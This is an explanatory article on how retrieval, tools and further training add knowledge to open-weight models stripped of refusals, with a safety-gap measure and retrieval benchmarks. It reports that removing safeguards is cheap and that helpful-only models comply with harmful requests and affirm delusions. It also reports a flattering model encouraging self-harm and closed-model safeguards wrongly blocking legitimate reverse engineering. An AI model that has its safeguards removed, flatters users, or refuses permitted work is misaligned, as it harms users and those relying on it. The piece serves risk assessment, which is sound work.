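# Adding domain knowledge to refusal-free AI models through retrieval and tools

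## What removing refusals changes and what it leaves missing

A refusal-free AI model is a language model that someone has changed after its release so that it no longer declines requests. It will try to answer anything, but it can use only what it learned in training and what it is given at the time of the request. Retrieval (finding documents relevant to a request and giving them to the model to read) and tools (programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator) both add information at the time of the request. Removing refusals leaves what the model learned in training unchanged or slightly worse, so retrieval and tools matter when judging the risks of these models.

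A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a corpus of trillions of fragments, and in doing so learns much about chemistry, tax law, football and other subjects. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and holds a conversation. This stage also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

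A closed model such as Claude runs on computers that the developer controls, so besides training the model to refuse, the developer can filter questions and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Most of these defences are lost with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can easily disable any filter released with the weights, and that no developer can recall a release. They give the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 rolled back an update to its closed GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

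Open-weight models and models that refuse less are still useful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in on its servers because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the reverse engineering involved as an attack. Developers also train "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with every request, to measure dangerous capabilities without interference from refusals.

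Outsiders can get much the same result from an open-weight model at little expense. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the policy research institute RAND, said in October 2026 that her team had found removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". Many people have done it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, which other users had repackaged 2.4 times each on average. The figure counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and a large part of it is small models that run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes removal from the largest models as uncertain and in many cases damaging to the model. Guerra's team worked with models it judged quite comparable to the frontier, so size is hardly a dependable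 barrier, though an inexpensive removal may still damage the model.

"Refusal-free" is also a matter of degree. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* studied five existing models that developers or outsiders had trained or altered to comply with every request. Most complied with almost all harmful requests, but one still refused often. Most also went along with users who expressed delusions. This matters for knowledge too, because a model that has stopped objecting to requests may also have stopped objecting to false premises.

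### Why the change releases knowledge and creates none

An overcautious model may refuse to state the usual adult dose of a common painkiller. The dose appears in thousands of its training documents, so it is very likely stored in the weights, and a version without refusals will probably state it correctly. The same model would have no reason to refuse a question about parking rules that a small town adopted last month, but it has no information about them, and removing refusals adds none. It may well answer anyway, in the same confident tone.

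Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterward. If that is right, refusal training mostly affects whether a model uses its knowledge, and undoing that training lets the model use it again.

Researchers call a broader version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which kind of response to give. The hypothesis is appealing and, in that form, rather vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make it precise by asking how much information a model still needs before it can do a task well. They write C(T_δ) for the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reaches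 a score of δ on a task T. For school arithmetic problems at 90% accuracy that program would presumably be very long, because it has to contain both the arithmetic and an understanding of English. They then write C(T_δ | θ) for the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model with weights θ. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

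On this reading, the hypothesis is that the second term on the right is small for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built several kinds of program (a little training data, a small patch to the weights, a compressed prompt) and measured their lengths, which gives an upper bound on the shortest length. They did this for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

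Critics of the hypothesis object that if the knowledge were already there, performance should level off after very little extra training, and on many tasks it does not. Measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly support this objection. With a model that had only been pretrained, they often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to get the best results. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance. So post-training makes the knowledge already in the model much easier to access.

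I don't think this damages the narrower claim about refusals, because people who remove them nearly always start from a model that has already been through post-training. That model can already answer well but doesn't do so for every request. However, the experiments did not include removing refusals, and they tested skills more than recall of facts, so they support the claim only indirectly. They also bear on the size of the missing piece. A 151-kilobyte file used to steer a skill the model already has is tiny compared with the weights, but it has room for roughly 25,000 words of plain English, enough for a fair-sized handbook of facts the model lacks.

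### Unlocking, adding capability, and three ways to fill a gap

Unlocking a model means removing its refusals so that it uses its existing abilities for any request. Adding capability means enabling a model to do what it could not do before, even with its refusals removed. If a refusal-free model fails a task, whatever then makes it succeed has added capability. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn that users can modify open models either to remove safeguards or to add harmful capabilities.

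When the thing missing is knowledge, there are three ways to supply it, and the town's parking rules will do for all of them.

One way to add the missing knowledge is further training. Someone collects a town's rules, and perhaps a few hundred questions and answers about them, and continues adjusting the model's weights on this material. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, gives the example of training on text from a language or culture that the original corpus left out, and notes that such customisation typically takes far less expertise and computing power than building a new model. The knowledge becomes parametric, meaning that the model can recall it from its weights alone. When the town amends its rules, the model has to be trained again.

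Another way to add knowledge is to put the text in the context, which is whatever the model has to read when it answers. A user can paste in the rules and then ask the question. The weights don't change and the knowledge is gone when the conversation ends, but if a rule is amended, the user only has to paste in a newer file. Retrieval automates the choice of what to paste, which becomes necessary once the relevant page is among ten thousand others. Unlike recall, this method requires the model to find the applicable clause, read it correctly and use it instead of whatever it would otherwise have guessed.

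The third route is to connect tools. The model writes a call, such as a query to the town's permit database or a line of code that calculates a fee. A separate program runs the call, and the result goes into the context, where the model reads it and continues. An agent is a model that runs in this kind of loop, choosing each action based on the last result. Like the previous route, tools add text to the context, but they can also provide information that no document contains, such as the answer to a calculation nobody has done before.

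Only further training changes the model's weights. Retrieval and tools work the same way on open and closed models, and whether or not the model refuses requests, although a refusal can still block the final answer. None of the three gives anyone the ability to carry out a task in the physical world. Guerra makes this point about biological weapons, where getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

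### Compliance times accuracy

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a software package for comparing a model with and without its safeguards, combines willingness and knowledge in one simple measure:

effective capability = compliance rate × accuracy when the model complies

The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model attempts to answer. If a model complies with 5% of the requests in some field and answers 60% of those correctly, its effective capability is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. Removing every refusal without changing the model's knowledge raises this to 1.00 × 0.60, or 60%. The *Toolkit* calls the difference, here 57 percentage points, the safety gap. Once the model complies with every request, any further rise has to come from accuracy. If both compliance and accuracy change, the share of the rise credited to each depends on which change comes first. The measure can also show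 damage from the removal. If accuracy falls to 50%, effective capability is 50% instead of 60%.

The 5% compliance rate is only an illustration, and it is probably far too low for most open-weight models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 398 biology questions that a model should not answer for the general public. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, but even the best open-weight model refused less than half. With 50% compliance and the same accuracy, removing refusals doubles effective capability from 30% to 60%, compared with a twentyfold rise in the first example. Some models have no refusals left to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use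 biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. With such a model, any further gain for a user would have to come from better accuracy.

A model's compliance rate also varies with the subject of the request. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that compliance among five open-weight models ranged from 14.7% on requests about trafficking to 85.7% on requests about surveillance, and that the subject explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Multiplying average compliance by average accuracy can therefore misestimate how often a model gives a correct answer. Suppose a model complies with 80% of requests in a field where its answers are right 30% of the time, and with 10% in a field where they are right 90% of the time. It correctly answers an average of 16.5% of requests across the two fields, but multiplying average compliance (45%) by average accuracy (60%) gives 27%.

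The *Toolkit*'s method has a version of this problem. Measuring effective capability directly would require realistic dangerous requests and expert answers to mark against. The *Toolkit* instead measures compliance on one set of open-ended requests and accuracy on a separate benchmark that stands in for dangerous knowledge, then multiplies the two and presents the result as a proxy. The benchmark it names uses multiple-choice questions, which somewhat overstate a model's ability. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores 60% may know the answers to only about 47% of the questions and have guessed some of the rest correctly. Picking out a correct option is also easier than writing a correct answer from scratch.

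A benchmark like this can also understate what a model can do. Evaluators usually give the model only the question and its options, so the accuracy term measures parametric knowledge. The same weights with a folder of documents or a search engine attached form a different system, which could be a good deal more accurate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, counts tool use, agent designs and further training among the improvements after pretraining that make present test results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. Testing of open-weight models is thin even without accounting for such improvements. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how evaluators had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the approaches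 they propose for models that anyone can modify, and most met none.

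## How retrieval supplies knowledge, and where it fails

How much retrieval helps a model depends on whether the search finds the right text and on what the model then does with it.

### Finding the right passage

Suppose a clockmaker asks which metal to use for a pendulum rod that should stay almost the same length as the room warms. A good answer is Invar, an alloy of iron and nickel that expands by about 1.2 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, compared with 11 to 15 millionths for ordinary steel. Many models could give this answer from memory, but retrieval would work the same way for an alloy that appears only in a company's unpublished test reports.

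Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into short passages, because a whole handbook may not fit in the context and most of it would be irrelevant. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They also put the article's title at the start of each passage, which helps when a passage calls its subject only "the alloy".

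A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, 768 of them in this system, and it works like a position on a map where texts with related meanings lie close together. A second encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length. To score how well a passage p matches a question q, the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

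sim(q, p) = E_Q(q)ᵀ E_P(p)

E_Q(q) is the question's vector, E_P(p) is the passage's vector, and the raised T is standard notation for multiplying two lists this way. If the vectors had only two numbers each, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (2, 0.5) would score 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. A passage's vector doesn't depend on the question, so the program can compute all 21 million in advance and store them in an index. When the clockmaker's question arrives, the program computes one new vector and picks the passages with the highest scores.

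Training on questions paired with passages that answer them teaches the encoders to score each true pair above mismatched ones. Karpukhin and colleagues found that encoders trained on only 1,000 pairs beat standard keyword search on one set of questions.

Vector search has an advantage over keyword search because it matches by meaning. "Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Keyword search has trouble matching it to a useful passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron". On questions that people had typed into Google, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time with vector search and 59.1% with keyword search. Keyword search did better on one of the five question sets, by 68.8% to 63.2%. The people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them, so they tended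 to reuse its words. Keyword search may also work better for an engineer who types an exact part number.

### Answering from the passages

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected this kind of search to a model that writes answers. Their formula for the probability of an answer is:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The term p(z | x) is the weight the search gives passage z for this question, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes y after reading the question and that passage. The sign Σ means adding up over passages. In practice the sum covers only a limited number of top-scoring passages, so the result is an approximation that gives every other passage no weight.

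Each passage's weight is proportional to exp(d(z)ᵀq(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the vectors of the passage and the question, and their inner product is the similarity score. A passage that scores one point higher therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight.

In an invented example for the clockmaker, the search returns a passage about Invar with a score of 4.5, one about Kovar (an alloy that expands at about the same rate as a common type of glass) with 3.5, and a biography of Invar's discoverer, Charles-Édouard Guillaume, with 2. Their weights are then 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. If the model answers "Invar" with probability 0.95 after reading about Invar, 0.30 after reading about Kovar and 0.60 after reading the biography, the overall probability of that answer is 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.60, or about 0.77.

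Many later systems skip the sum and put all the selected passages in the context together. The model then has to work out that the passage about Kovar is irrelevant. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with five passages per question and found that the benefit depended on the model's size and prior training.

Lewis and colleagues also tested where their system's answers come from. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With an index of Wikipedia from the matching year, it answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. When they swapped the indexes, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 office holders and 4% for the 2018 ones. They didn't change the model's weights between runs, so the difference must have come from the documents. However, they had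 trained this system to work with retrieved passages, so the test doesn't show that other models can use them equally well.

### Local collections, web search and agents

Those indexes were fixed local collections. A fixed collection contains only what someone has put in it, and it goes out of date until someone replaces it. But it works without an internet connection or an outside company, and it returns the same passages every time for the same question.

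A live web search reaches far more material, including pages published the same day. But it depends on a search provider, which ranks the results, charges for queries and can withdraw the service. The results also change from day to day, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better search.

A single search, local or online, works best when the question resembles the passage that answers it. An agent can search repeatedly, using each result to write the next query, and find documents that the original question would not have matched. This takes more time and computing power, and it depends on the model writing good queries and stopping at the right time.

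Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured the effects of the search method and the agent separately. They built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents around hard questions written for web-browsing agents. Each question required about six documents on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with a strong vector search, making about 22 searches per question. The older GPT-4.1 made about ten searches and answered only 14.6% correctly with keyword search. When the researchers gave it all the evidence, it answered 93.5% correctly, so it could evidently use the documents but had mostly failed to find them.

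These are 2025 models, and newer agents probably search better. The collection was easier to search than the open web in one way, because the researchers kept only the 830 of 1,266 original questions for which they could secure the evidence. But the agents saw only the opening of each document, which made the task harder, and for 13.5% of the questions that opening never included the answer.

An agent doesn't always need an index either. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents searched the same collection from the command line, without preparing vectors in advance.

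### Splitting accuracy into parts

A simple formula separates the search from the reading:

P(correct) = r·u + (1 − r)·b

P(correct) is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Here, r is the chance that the search finds the right passage, u is the model's accuracy when it does, and b is the model's accuracy when it doesn't. With the made-up values r = 0.7, u = 0.9 and b = 0.3, P(correct) is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, or 72%. Raising r by ten percentage points from there adds six points to the total, raising u by ten adds seven, and raising b by ten adds three.

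b can be much lower than the model's accuracy with no documents, because an irrelevant passage may stop a model from using what it already knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context, and about six points fewer with retrieved passages. Without documents, it correctly named the American football team that Colin Kaepernick played for, but with them it replied that it had too little information. When the researchers gave it true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 attempts.

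This happened because the model strictly followed an instruction to answer only from the context. The test without documents had to use a different instruction, so the six-point gap is approximate. The questions also covered famous people and things the model already knew about.

Retrieval helps when r·u + (1 − r)·b is greater than c, the model's accuracy without retrieval. If u is larger than b, this means r must exceed (c − b) / (u − b). With the illustrative values above and c = 0.5, the search must find the right passage for more than a third of questions. With b = 0 and c = 0.837, as in the experiment, it would have to find the right passage for more than 83.7% of questions, even if the model read every passage perfectly. Retrieval is therefore most useful on subjects the model knows poorly.

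Other systems answer correctly much more often when retrieval doesn't supply the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a sufficient context as one with enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. When the context was insufficient, leading models at the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. These results are not directly comparable, because the models and questions were different and an insufficient context may still contain part of the answer.

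Joren and colleagues also found that u depends on the model. When the context was sufficient, larger models such as GPT-4o did very well, but smaller ones such as Gemma 2 still often made things up or declined to answer. Better search alone would not fix this problem, which matters here because many refusal-free models are small.

### How much retrieval added in four fields

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured these quantities for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on four collections: Wikipedia, annual reports from six technology companies, parts of the US legal code, and 50 patents. Each question required one to four separate facts. The table gives the model's accuracy with and without retrieval, averaged over nine search methods, and how often the top ten passages contained all the facts a question needed.

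| Collection | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain in points | All facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74% | 81% | 7 | 81% |
| Company reports | 42% | 56% | 14 | 42% |
| US law | 26% | 46% | 20 | 35% |
| Patents | 25% | 58% | 33 | 61% |

The gain was largest where the model knew least, but prior knowledge doesn't explain everything. The model started from almost the same accuracy on law and patents, yet retrieval added 20 points on law and 33 on patents. This is probably because the search found complete evidence much more often for patents, as the last column shows.

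Cho and Lee then looked at questions that the model could not answer alone but for which the search had found everything it needed. The model answered 82% to 83% of these correctly for company reports and law, but 71% for patents, so it had more trouble using technical text. When the model could answer alone but the search results were incomplete, its accuracy was around 50% in the three specialised fields and only 9.6% on Wikipedia. Much as in *In RAG We Trust?*, incomplete documents led the model to abandon correct answers it could give without them.

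Partial evidence could also help. Of the company-report questions that the model could not answer without retrieval and for which the search missed some of the facts, it still got 25% right. Lewis and colleagues described one way this can happen. Their system needed a retrieved passage to start writing the title of a Hemingway novel but could finish it from memory.

These gains come from a single model and fairly small collections of 3,000 to 4,000 passages each. Another OpenAI model wrote the questions from the passages, so the collection always contained the answer, which isn't guaranteed for a real user's question.

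### How retrieval goes wrong

If no document in the collection covers a subject, r is zero for every question about it, and better ranking cannot help. A basic vector search will still return something, because it selects the nearest passages however far away they are. A clockmaker whose collection covers only steel will get passages about steel, whatever the question. Lewis and colleagues' results with swapped indexes give an idea of the damage: accuracy fell from around 70% to 12% or less.

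Even when the right passage exists, the search may return a similar one instead. Invar and Kovar are both iron-nickel alloys known for how they expand, so passages about them will have similar vectors, but a passage about Kovar gives the wrong expansion figure for an Invar pendulum. Cho and Lee found this problem in collections full of near-duplicates. Of the three specialised collections, the legal code's passages were the most alike, and a strong vector search found complete evidence for only 41% of its questions. The same search found complete evidence for 63% of questions on the patents, which were the least alike. Three collections are too few to establish a rule. Repetition can also help, because a fact that appears in several places gives the search several chances to find it.

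Conflicting sources are more a reading problem than a search problem. One passage may give Invar's expansion as 1.2 millionths per degree and another as about 0.63. Both can be correct, because extra-pure grades expand less, but a model given the figures without the grades can't tell which one applies. Joren and colleagues count contradictory contexts as insufficient unless they also contain information that resolves the contradiction.

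A source may also be false. A context can be sufficient in their sense and still support a wrong answer, so the r in the formula has to refer to passages that are both correct and relevant. *In RAG We Trust?* included corrupted passages in its experiments, and a model that answers only from its context cannot check them against anything else. Refusal-free models may be more likely to accept false passages. Most of those tested in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* went along with users' delusions, although trusting a user is not quite the same as trusting a document.

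The hardest questions need facts from several texts. Suppose the clockmaker wants to know where the discoverer of the alloy in the 1898 Riefler clock was born. One passage links the clock to Invar, another links Invar to Guillaume, and a third gives his birthplace as Fleurier in Switzerland. The third passage mentions neither the clock nor its maker, so a search with the original question will probably miss it. An agent could find it with three simple searches, using a name from each result in the next search.

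Cho and Lee found that a single search can do very badly when a question needs several facts. For company reports, a strong vector search put the necessary evidence in its top ten results for 90.1% of questions that needed one fact. For questions that needed four, it found all four only 8.5% of the time, compared with about 66% if each fact had independently had the same 90.1% chance. The search still found 58% of the necessary facts on average, but near-identical passages repeated some facts and crowded out others. On Wikipedia, where passages overlap much less, it found all four facts 66.4% of the time.

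### Tasks with many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the system succeeds at each with the illustrative probability of 0.72 from earlier. It then completes all ten with probability 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. The system would need about 93% accuracy at every step to have an even chance of completing the task.

Independence means that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Real steps are often not independent, because how well the collection covers a subject affects all of them. Successes therefore tend to occur together, which makes the chance of completing all ten steps higher than 4%. It would be 72% if the steps always succeeded or failed together. Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, as when several facts competed for the same ten places in Cho and Lee's experiment, and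 then multiplication gives too high an estimate.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If the system noticed every failure and retried once with the same odds, its chance of success at each step would rise to about 92%, and its chance of completing all ten steps to about 44%. Repeated search lets an agent retry in this way, but only if it can tell that the first attempt failed. Joren and colleagues found that even the large models often gave a wrong answer when the context was insufficient and they should have declined. The researchers then used the model's confidence and a separate judgement of whether the context was sufficient to decide when the model should answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, so most undetected errors probably remained.

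## How far retrieval can replace training

Someone who has documents that a model lacks can train the model on them or put them in a store for it to search. Retrieval replaces a good deal of training when the model lacks a fact, but much less when it lacks a concept or can't reason its way through the problem. A model with a good library therefore still needs knowledge of its own.

### A scaling law for retrieval

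Singh and colleagues measured how training and retrieval trade off. They trained models of six sizes from scratch, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one). Each model then answered questions with document stores of different sizes, up to 20 tokens per parameter. The stores held other documents from the same body of web text, so the researchers knew what each model had trained on and what it could only look up. They fitted this formula to the results:

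L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store.

P(N, D) is the perplexity without retrieval. It has its own formula, A(N/10⁹)^(−α) + B(D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀, which falls towards a floor of L₀ as the model and its training data grow. Everything after the minus sign in the main formula is the improvement from retrieval:

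- C sets the size of the improvement on a particular benchmark.
- (N/10⁹)^(−δ) compares the model with one of a billion parameters. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more.
- ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) compares its training with ten tokens per parameter. If ζ is positive, models with less training for their size gain more.
- log(1 + ηR/10⁹) gives the effect of the store's size. Once the store is large, each doubling adds about the same amount, so every further improvement takes more text than the last. η determines how small a store can be and still help.

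For questions people typed into Google, the fitted values were δ = 0.604 and ζ = 0.258. With the same store and the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model with 136 million parameters therefore gains about 3.3 times as much as a model with 1 billion (0.136^(−0.604)). Raising the training from 10 to 100 tokens per parameter cuts the gain to 55% of what it was (10^(−0.258)). Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, all except a test of common sense and a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

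The researchers could not determine η. On every benchmark, the fitted value reached the upper limit they had set, one million, so even their smallest stores were too large to show where the benefit begins. With η at that limit, a billion-parameter model gains only 22% more from 20 billion stored tokens than from one billion.

The measured gains levelled off even sooner. At one stored token per parameter, models already had a median of 91% of the largest gain measured at any store size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that means a store of three billion tokens. That is still very large, but the store was a random sample of the web, and hardly any of it was relevant to any given question. A collection chosen for its subject could probably be far smaller.

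The formula predicted results for new combinations of model size and training with an average error of 6.3%. A simpler formula, in which every model gains equally from a store, had an error of 7.0%. The improvement is small, though it appeared on all nine benchmarks.

Singh and colleagues also filled retrieval stores with documents that the models had already trained on. For models of 728 million parameters or more, these stores still gave 72% to 92% of the gain from new documents. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the models text they had seen but could not recall reliably. This makes open-book tests of refusal-free models harder to interpret, because documents that improve a model's answers may supply knowledge its weights lack or help it use knowledge they partly hold.

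Perplexity can also improve without the model getting more questions right. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and a wrong option 4%, and retrieved passages raise these to 10% and 12%. The correct option is now ten times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. In a larger model, retrieval might move the correct option from 30% to 36% and the wrong one from 32% to 30%. The correct option's probability rises much less, but the model now gets the question right.

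In the experiments, smaller models with less training mostly gained more in the probability of the correct answer, while larger models with more training gained more in accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks where the researchers could fit accuracy reliably. Accuracy matters more for judging what someone could do with a model and a library.

All of these models are far weaker than today's strongest. The largest has about a fortieth of the parameters of gpt-oss-120b, and none trained on more than 100 billion tokens, while current models train on trillions. The formula predicted the 3-billion-parameter model fairly well from the smaller ones, with an error of 5.3%, but the increase in size was small. Larger models' accuracy advantage must also shrink at some point, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little left to gain.

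### Whether a model must already know the field

If larger models with more training answer more questions correctly from the same passages, a model may have to know a field before it can use the field's literature. The results in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) seem to support this. Pandey tested five models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters and sorted the questions by whether each model could answer them without documents.

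A 7-billion-parameter model could answer 18.5% of the questions alone. With passages from a search, it answered 8.0% of the questions it had previously got wrong, but it lost 51.2% of those it had got right. The net change in accuracy was:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points

When Pandey instead supplied a passage containing the answer, the same calculation gave a gain of only 4.2 points. He also told a 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore the passages if they didn't help, which made almost no difference.

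The collection probably explains much of the result. It held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer to only 16.3% of the questions. Even the passages counted as containing the answer are doubtful, because Pandey identified them by searching for the answer's words and found a match for 756 of 1,000 questions in this small sample. Many of those passages probably mention the right name or date in an unrelated context, in which case a model that declines to answer is behaving sensibly.

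The marking was also strict, requiring answers to match the expected wording. Under more lenient marking, the 7-billion-parameter model used the supplied passage to answer about 21% of the questions it had missed, instead of 14.6%. Most of the models were compressed, which can reduce their ability. But an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24.0% to 17.5%, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

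A subject that no model could know well gives a cleaner test. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses The Dark Eye, a German role-playing game set in a fictional world. The researchers built a collection of about 1.1 million tokens from three of the game's sourcebooks. With a model's help, they wrote 585 questions, each answerable from a single section. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

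Without the books, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 1.34 and a 235-billion-parameter model averaged 1.32, so the larger model did no better. With the books, the smaller model averaged between 3.4 and 3.9, depending on how the researchers split the text, whether the model reasoned before answering, and in which language it reasoned. In the best setting, 55% of its answers got the top rating.

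A model can therefore use documents about a world whose facts it doesn't know. But the model had already learned most of the concepts it needed to understand Aventuria, such as rivers, markets and taxes, from ordinary text.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) suppressed factual recall by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with numbered placeholders. They trained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this text, and matching models on the original. At 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the model trained without names answered 2.1% of one set of factual questions from memory, compared with 27.3% for its counterpart. With retrieved passages, it answered 44.9% of another set, compared with 35.7% for its counterpart. When the models could decide whether to search, the one trained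 without names searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers.

The near-zero recall is partly due to the test, because the researchers also replaced names in the questions, and a model can't recall where a person was born if the question doesn't name them. They also trained each model further on every benchmark, so the results may not carry over to general-purpose models. Removing names also leaves concepts in the text, so a model can still learn what a capital city is without learning which city is the capital of France.

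These two studies make it unlikely that a model must know a field's facts before it can use the field's documents, but they don't test whether it must also understand the field's concepts. Filtering a whole subject out of the training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, is a harsher test.

### Training on the same documents

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared retrieval with further training in three models of about 7 billion parameters, using events from 2024 that happened after the models' original training. One version of each model trained on the raw text about the events, another trained on questions and answers written from that text, and a third searched the text without further training. Guessing on the multiple-choice test would score 25%.

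| Model | No added knowledge | Trained on raw text | Retrieval | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Retrieval more than doubled the accuracy of models the same size as the one that lost three points in Pandey's test, so small models are evidently not always bad at using documents. Here, though, the collection covered the questions and the models only had to pick an option.

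Training on questions and answers did best, but it also taught the models the format of the test. Different models wrote the practice and test questions, but they worked from the same passages, so some of the questions probably covered the same facts. The results may understate how well training on raw text can work, because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and froze the original weights.

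In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) also found that training on raw text works poorly. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages and tested them on facts about 100 people and places. They scored each model by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer, averaged across questions. The scores rose and fell from one pass through the pages to the next, so the researchers compared retrieval with the best point in each model's training.

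For people and places that appeared rarely in the original training data, retrieval from the same pages scored 5 to 11 points higher than the best trained version. For common ones, retrieval scored the same with two of the models and 6 points higher with the smallest. These results are more convincing because the best trained version was picked in hindsight, which favours training. Training also damaged unrelated skills from the first pass, except when the researchers restricted the changes so tightly that the models learned almost nothing.

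Training works better when the same facts appear in many forms. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a large body of new text generated from the source documents. Its accuracy without retrieval rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. Retrieval was a strong baseline because the search found the right passage almost every time. Using both methods worked better than retrieval alone, so the model had learned something from training that the retrieved passages didn't contain.

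Even elaborate training leaves large gaps in a model's knowledge. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reconstruct documents and then to answer questions about them. Afterward, they merged it with the original model to restore its general skills. It answered 50.5% of new questions about the documents correctly, compared with 42.4% after ordinary training on questions and answers. About half of its answers were still wrong, even though the correct answers could all have been looked up in the documents.

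Training and retrieval can also interfere with each other. *ChipLingo* (2026), a project to train models for chip design, reports that a model with more domain training tended to ignore retrieved documents and answer from memory. To correct this, the developers trained it on examples with relevant, irrelevant and incomplete passages, so that it would learn when to use retrieved text.

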